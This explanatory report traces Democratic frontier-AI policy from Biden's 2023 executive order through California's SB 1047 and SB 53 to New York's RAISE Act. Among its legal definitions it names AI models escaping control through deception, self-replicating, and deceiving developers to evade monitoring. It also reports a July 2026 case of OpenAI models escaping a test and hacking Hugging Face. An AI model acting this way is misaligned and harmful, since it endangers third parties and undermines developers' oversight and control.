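# Democratic politicians on frontier AI safety, from Biden's executive order to SB 53

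## Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and only a handful of companies can afford to build one. Since 2023 Democratic politicians have written most of the American rules for these companies, beginning with President Joe Biden and then in the legislatures of California and New York. Other Democrats have blocked or weakened some of these rules. Nobody can predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, so lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

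Democrats argue for AI rules using three main framings, which differ in the kind of harm a politician puts first. The civil-rights framing is about automated systems that treat people unfairly. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) gave the example of Black Americans who could not get a kidney transplant because an AI system had rated their risk of kidney disease too low. The jobs framing is about employers who use AI to replace or monitor their staff. The catastrophic-risk framing is about a model that contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

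Biden used an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Such an order has legal force only where it rests on the Constitution or on powers Congress has already granted. A president cannot use one to create a new regulator with its own budget, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Overriding state law, known as preemption, usually requires an act of Congress rather than an executive order. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

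### What developers had to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles covering security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Section 4.2 mattered most for the companies building frontier models.

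Section 4.2 relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to use that power on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called its weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; running powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the version its developer sold had safeguards.

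Developers of these models, and companies that showed an intent to develop one, had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response.

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write red-teaming guidance. Until then, companies had to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests or let the Commerce Department stop a release.

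Biden also set interim thresholds, which Commerce was to replace with its own and keep up to date. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, housed in one data centre with fast internal networking, had to report its location and total computing power. Biden used his emergency economic powers to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

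A common rule of thumb shows where the 10^26 line falls. Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

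6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25.

This model falls just under the line. With about 16.7 trillion tokens its developer would reach it. A cluster that exactly met the order's other threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would need a million seconds to perform 10^26 operations, or eleven and a half days. (Real clusters run well below that speed.)

The formula covers only the first and usually largest stage of training. The Commerce Department's later draft reporting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also counted fine-tuning as training. The developer in the example could therefore cross the threshold by fine-tuning the model, without adding text to the first stage.

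### Is compute the right thing to count?

A compute threshold is attractive because developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, while dangerous abilities show up only in testing, sometimes late. Training compute is also hard to misreport, since it depends on how many chips ran for how long, and the threshold doesn't affect small companies. The Commerce Department estimated in its draft rule that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the 10^26 threshold was still above all or virtually all models then in use. Biden had aimed the order at the next generation of models.

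In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds. These thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, but the relationship between the two changes over time. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the benefit at low cost. Conversely, a very large model may be harmless.

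Biden's drafters had anticipated part of this objection. They told Commerce to keep revising the conditions, and they set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, in effect conceding that a small model can be dangerous if its training data are. The importance of the objection also depends on what the threshold triggers. Under section 4.2, a company covered by mistake spent some hours on paperwork. Missing a model that should have been covered was a more serious error, because the government would receive no report on it. California legislators later put the same 10^26 figure into state law.

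### Civil rights and workers

The civil-rights half of the order had a longer history. In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced that it would write a statement of the public's rights in the age of algorithms, and a year later it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson and colleagues described the year of panels and listening sessions behind it and set out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, control over one's data, notice and an explanation when an automated system affects someone, and a human being to turn to when it goes wrong. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) highlighted its call for designers to assess systems for equity and use representative data. The blueprint was not binding, and Digital Watch's *US White House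 publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* classed it as guidance.

Executive Order 14110 cites the Blueprint in its statement of principles, and section 7 turns some of the five protections into instructions, most clearly on public benefits. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan for automated systems that states use to run benefits. The plan had to address notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers, which closely match the Blueprint's last two protections. Section 7 also required the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. It required the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring.

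The order's short Section 6 covers workers. Biden asked the Council of Economic Advisers for a report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department for another on how existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could help workers displaced by AI. The department was also to publish good practice for employers and remind them that they must pay employees for all hours worked, even when software monitors the work.

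Biden placed a new duty on private companies to address catastrophic risk, while on civil rights and jobs he mostly directed agencies to study, advise and enforce existing laws. This was partly because the United States had decades of anti-discrimination statutes that could be applied to AI but no statute on dangerous models, so for those Biden relied on a defence procurement statute. Broader protections for civil rights or jobs needed Congress, where Democrats later introduced bills on both.

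Supporters of each framing found something to welcome in the order. The American Civil Liberties Union praised its attention to discrimination but objected that Biden had postponed limits on police and national-security uses. The text supports that objection, since it asked for a report on policing and a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also welcomed the order, although section 6 gave unions no new right to bargain over AI. Section 4.2 gave people worried mainly about catastrophe the first federal requirement that developers disclose dangerous capabilities, but its weakness was that it required only disclosure. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, dismissed the whole order as red tape.

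### What agencies had done by January 2025

The Commerce Department sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. So the government collected the information described in section 4.2 at least once.

The department had also announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST two days after Biden signed the order. The order does not mention an institute, but the testing guidelines it assigned to NIST became much of the institute's work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Section 4.2 required companies only to report on their own tests, whereas these agreements let government staff test the models themselves, though they were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)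 points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results and did not cover other frontier companies.

The Labor Department published its AI principles for employers in 2024, and the Justice Department finished its report on AI in criminal justice that December. The White House budget office issued two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI.

Commerce did not propose a permanent reporting system until 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and the system never took effect. Under the draft, a company planning to cross a threshold within six months would notify the department by email each quarter. Officials would reply with questions on the subjects in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have to keep filing until it had reported nothing to declare for seven quarters in a row. Commerce also proposed to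 widen the definition of a computing cluster by dropping the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, but to raise the networking speed at which the rule would cover a cluster. It left biological models to a separate survey. It expected the survey to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours or so a year.

Because of the statute the draft rule relied on, Commerce had to justify questions about bioweapons and self-replicating models as a matter of industrial supply. It argued that the military would come to depend on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them. Comments closed on 11 October. A month later AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence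 Models* (2024). Biden left office before Commerce completed either this rule or the one on foreign customers of cloud companies, which it had proposed in January 2024.

### The repeal

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg). According to Trump in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening section (Federal Register, 2025), Trump criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but gives no reason related to AI.

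The civil-rights provisions in section 7 relied on two earlier Biden orders, Executive Order 14091 on racial equity and Executive Order 14074 on policing. Trump revoked both the same day as the AI order, so a later president who reissued section 7 word for word would be citing orders no longer in force.

Trump gave his reasons for the repeal three days later in Executive Order 14179. The order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025), an attack on the civil-rights framing of Biden's order more than on its reporting rules. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have them suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". He gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite its two memoranda and asked for a national action plan within 180 days.

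The White House made the economic argument in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and warned that his requirements would stifle private innovation. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal in similar terms, and Republicans in Congress had argued that a law for mobilising industry in wartime gave the president no authority to regulate software.

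The charge of onerous control is hard to reconcile with section 4.2 as Commerce applied it. At most 15 companies met the reporting threshold, none needed permission to train or release anything, and 5,000 hours of reporting a year is a small burden for firms of that size. The fact sheet names no specific requirement. The complaint about authority is more serious. Commerce was using a power to survey the defence industry as the basis for permanent oversight of a general-purpose technology, and a future administration could have asked for much more on the same basis.

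### What lapsed and what survived

The reporting requirement lapsed immediately, along with the deadlines and instructions in the sections on workers and civil rights. The Defense Production Act is still law, so another president could revive the requirement without asking Congress. The budget office replaced its two memoranda in April 2025.

The AI Safety Institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but the tasks he listed for CAISI were more familiar. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign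 AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie concluded that the core mission had continued. That is a fair reading for catastrophic risk, but the new tasks do not include discrimination.

A year later Trump moved some way back towards Biden's position. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears for American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically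 shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) treated the order as a reversal, and the Congressional Research Service noted that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

The 2026 order still differs greatly from Biden's. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not use compute to determine which models are covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified measurements of each model's skill at cyberattacks. This addresses the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for danger, but outsiders cannot check where the line is, and the order may not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but not with hacking. Companies that take part give up more than they did under section 4.2, because officials get the model itself. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading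 that would create mandatory licensing. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by statute, so only another act of Congress could abolish it.

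## California: from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, twelve days after the Commerce Department sent its first survey under Biden's order. The bill was much stricter than the order, which made developers tell the government about their tests. It would have forbidden them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and let the state sue them. According to Governor Gavin Newsom, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a state law could reach much of the industry.

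### What SB 1047 required

The version of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, but only if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year.

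Wiener aimed the bill at "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

Before it began training, a developer had to:

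- secure the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of following it.

The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run these tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

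A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of every copy the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model's weights did not have to switch off copies on other people's machines. But it had to take reasonable care that modified versions posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. This requirement worried supporters of open models, because nobody can foresee everything that others will do with published weights.

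The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members chosen by the governor. Its main job would have been to approve the state agency's regulations, such as the yearly update of the thresholds, though Newsom later described it as a body to oversee the development of frontier models.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation and ask a court to stop it. A developer that broke the safety rules would have faced a fine only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and a court could have added damages. Separate penalties, which did not depend on harm, would have covered retaliation against whistleblowers and breaches by auditors and the operators of computing clusters.

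### A fight among Democrats

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted no were Democrats, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. Another 15 members did not vote. The 48 votes in favour were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

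The best-known opponents were Democrats in Congress. Eight members from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom in August 2024 and urged him to veto the bill if it passed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) called this an unusual move. The members argued that the science of testing models was too young to support legal duties, that federal standards were not ready, and that liability would discourage companies from publishing open models. Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, added that the bill would punish small businesses and entrepreneurs. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, whose San Francisco seat Wiener won in November 2026, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

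Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had also written her own letter to Wiener. She complained that he had concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored already observable harms, such as discrimination, deepfakes, misinformation and job losses. Biden's executive order had addressed both kinds of risk, but Lofgren was now using civil rights and jobs as arguments against a California bill on catastrophic risk.

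Wiener replied that the bill would require only the largest developers to do what they had already promised. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him calling it a "commonsense measure" for that reason. He also pointed to the $100 million floor. In August, he had softened the bill by dropping a new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements.

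The cost floor is a good answer to Khanna, since a company that can spend $100 million on one training run is not a small business. Start-ups that build on other companies' open models could still have suffered indirectly, though. Wiener had a weaker answer on testing. Judges and auditors would have had to decide what "reasonable care" meant before the industry had agreed on how to test for these dangers. The bill required them to compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, which would have helped only if the rivals were careful.

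### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government. He objected to the bill's design.

Newsom argued first that size is a poor proxy for danger, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Compute thresholds do have this well-known weakness, but it is a reason to regulate some small models as well, and Newsom used it to leave the large ones alone. The AI blogger thezvi criticised the same passage in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold and an added revenue test, so he evidently thought the proxy good enough to use. His objection makes more sense as one about proportion, since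 an imperfect threshold matters less when crossing it means publishing documents than when it means audits and lawsuits.

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". How a model is used is the right test for discrimination, because software that harmlessly sorts holiday photographs can do harm when it sorts job applicants. The test works less well for catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability whatever most customers use it for, and the developer has little control over what a determined customer asks. Under the bill, a developer would have tested and audited the model as a whole, not individual functions such as summarising an email.

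Newsom's third argument was that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He offered no evidence that it would. The argument would also count against almost any partial safety rule, and more heavily against a weaker law than a stronger one.

Newsom had better grounds for asking that rules follow the evidence. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then writing guidance on national security risks, but that guidance was voluntary. Wiener responded to the veto by saying that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

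Newsom still presented himself as a regulator. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, and in his message he listed mostly current harms: deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, threats to infrastructure and disruption at work. These priorities were close to Lofgren's.

### The working group and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and Pelosi had cited her in opposing the bill.

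The group published its final report in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its motto was "trust but verify," meaning that companies would choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the government would gain ways to check.

Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July he added transparency duties for the largest companies. His office attributed these duties to the group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the amended bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

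Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) that the state could protect communities while the industry continued to thrive, and Wiener thanked him for helping to refine the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and reports that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

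### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

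The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

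Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. The law does not specify how safe a model must be, but a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. The company may change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

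The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must summarize in the report its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

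SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, though secondary sources disagree about the maximum. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

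| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
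| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Special whistleblower protection | All employees and some contractors | Staff responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New state board | Yes | No |

### Did late amendments weaken it?

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) focuses on late changes to who qualifies as a whistleblower.

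The final text supports the second criticism. The new protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who discovers a danger. California's general whistleblower statute still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation of the law. But SB 53 requires so little about how safe a model must be that a company could take a serious risk without committing a violation that the engineer could report.

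Legislators also widened the law in one respect. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowers the first figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

### The law's first test

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was close to what legislators had in mind, since the opening findings of SB 53 name both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Yet the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

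- **Access to a frontier model's weights.** Someone must gain access to, alter or steal the weights without permission, and this must result in death or bodily injury. Nobody reported an injury from the break-in.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the harm has to come from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** The models did escape the limits of their test, but this part again requires death or bodily injury.
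- **Deception of the developer.** No one has to be hurt here. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count. A model that finds a gap in its test environment and attacks a third party has not necessarily deceived anyone.

Three of the four parts require that harm has already occurred, and the fourth requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the system is poor at collecting reports of near misses. Aviation regulators, by contrast, learn a great deal from incidents in which nobody died.

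SB 1047's broader definition covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The break-in fits this wording far better, though OpenAI could have disputed that it increased that risk. The reporting deadline would have been 72 hours. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, and on reporting, the two texts support him. It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, because that depends on what an auditor would have concluded about OpenAI's test environment beforehand. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security turned out to apply to SB 53.

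OpenAI also wanted SB 53 changed, and said in August that it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The legislature had left many details to the agencies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the choices the agencies face: which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incoming incident reports. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and says New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation, and prepare for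 recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. The report's list of what the approach still lacks is more telling than its support for it, because some of its authors are close to the law. Cuéllar helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

### Newsom's order of September 2026

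In September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which directs state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI and a revival of parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

Like a president, a governor can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. The central requirements of SB 1047, such as the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the fines tied to training costs, would need a new statute. The order is easier to explain politically, because many Democrats expect Newsom to run for president in 2028 and his veto had become harder to defend after the break-in. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can rescind the order.

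## Alex Bores and Scott Wiener: the RAISE Act and two races for Congress

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed a stricter bill on the same subject, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, led the work on it. Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost, while Wiener ran in San Francisco and won. Groups with money from AI companies and their investors spent millions on the two races.

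Bores is a former computer engineer who once worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that he quit during Trump's first term over what he said were concerns about its work on immigration enforcement. He argues for AI rules largely in terms of power. In a statement to them, he described the choice as "regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't", and listed teachers and tech workers among his supporters. That argument can appeal to people worried about their jobs as well as those worried about catastrophe, though the RAISE Act deals only with catastrophe. Gounardes made a simpler case in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), where he compared AI to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

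### What the legislature passed and what Hochul signed

The June bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the rule that had made SB 1047 so controversial. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to write a safety protocol before release, share it with the authorities, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

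Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, proposed scaling back the bill after technology companies lobbied her, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would pass her changes in the new year. They did, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

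The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the June text with one that closely follows SB 53 and drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom had moved from a ban to a disclosure law by vetoing one bill and signing another, while Hochul negotiated the change in exchange for her signature.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | SB 53 |
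|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Size of catastrophe | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
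| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

Some early summaries mix the two versions of the RAISE Act. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the earlier version's figure of 100 deaths with California's 50.

Because the law now uses revenue rather than compute spending to decide which companies it covers, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little could train a very large model and still escape most of the law's duties, as it could in California.

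The difference that lawyers and journalists mention most often is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident, but it may not matter much because the law covers so few incidents. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate defined a reportable incident in nearly the same words as SB 1047, so a model acting on its own could count if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's four-part definition instead. Even if the law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have gone unreported in New York too.

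Other differences could matter more. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to administer the law. Wiley notes that this office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it might be able to make developers report near misses without new legislation. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying their share of the programme's costs and filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. For a private company, the statement includes the owners of 5% or more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

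New York's law is weaker than California's on whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final law omits the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. The final law also drops the draft's requirement for an annual independent audit. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish or report, makes false statements or violates its own framework, but private citizens cannot.

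### The preemption fight

In May 2025, while New York's legislators were working on the RAISE Act, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. In California alone, the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 laws from the previous year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). It also threatened 30 bills then before the California legislature, including one on insurers that use AI to deny health care.

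The moratorium covered so much that Democrats with quite different worries about AI had the same reason to oppose it. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts attacked it on civil-rights grounds. She warned that AI could become "the latest chapter in America's history of exploiting marginalized groups" (Office of Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley, *In Hearing, Pressley Emphasizes Need to Regulate AI*, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with nearly every Republican voting to remove it.

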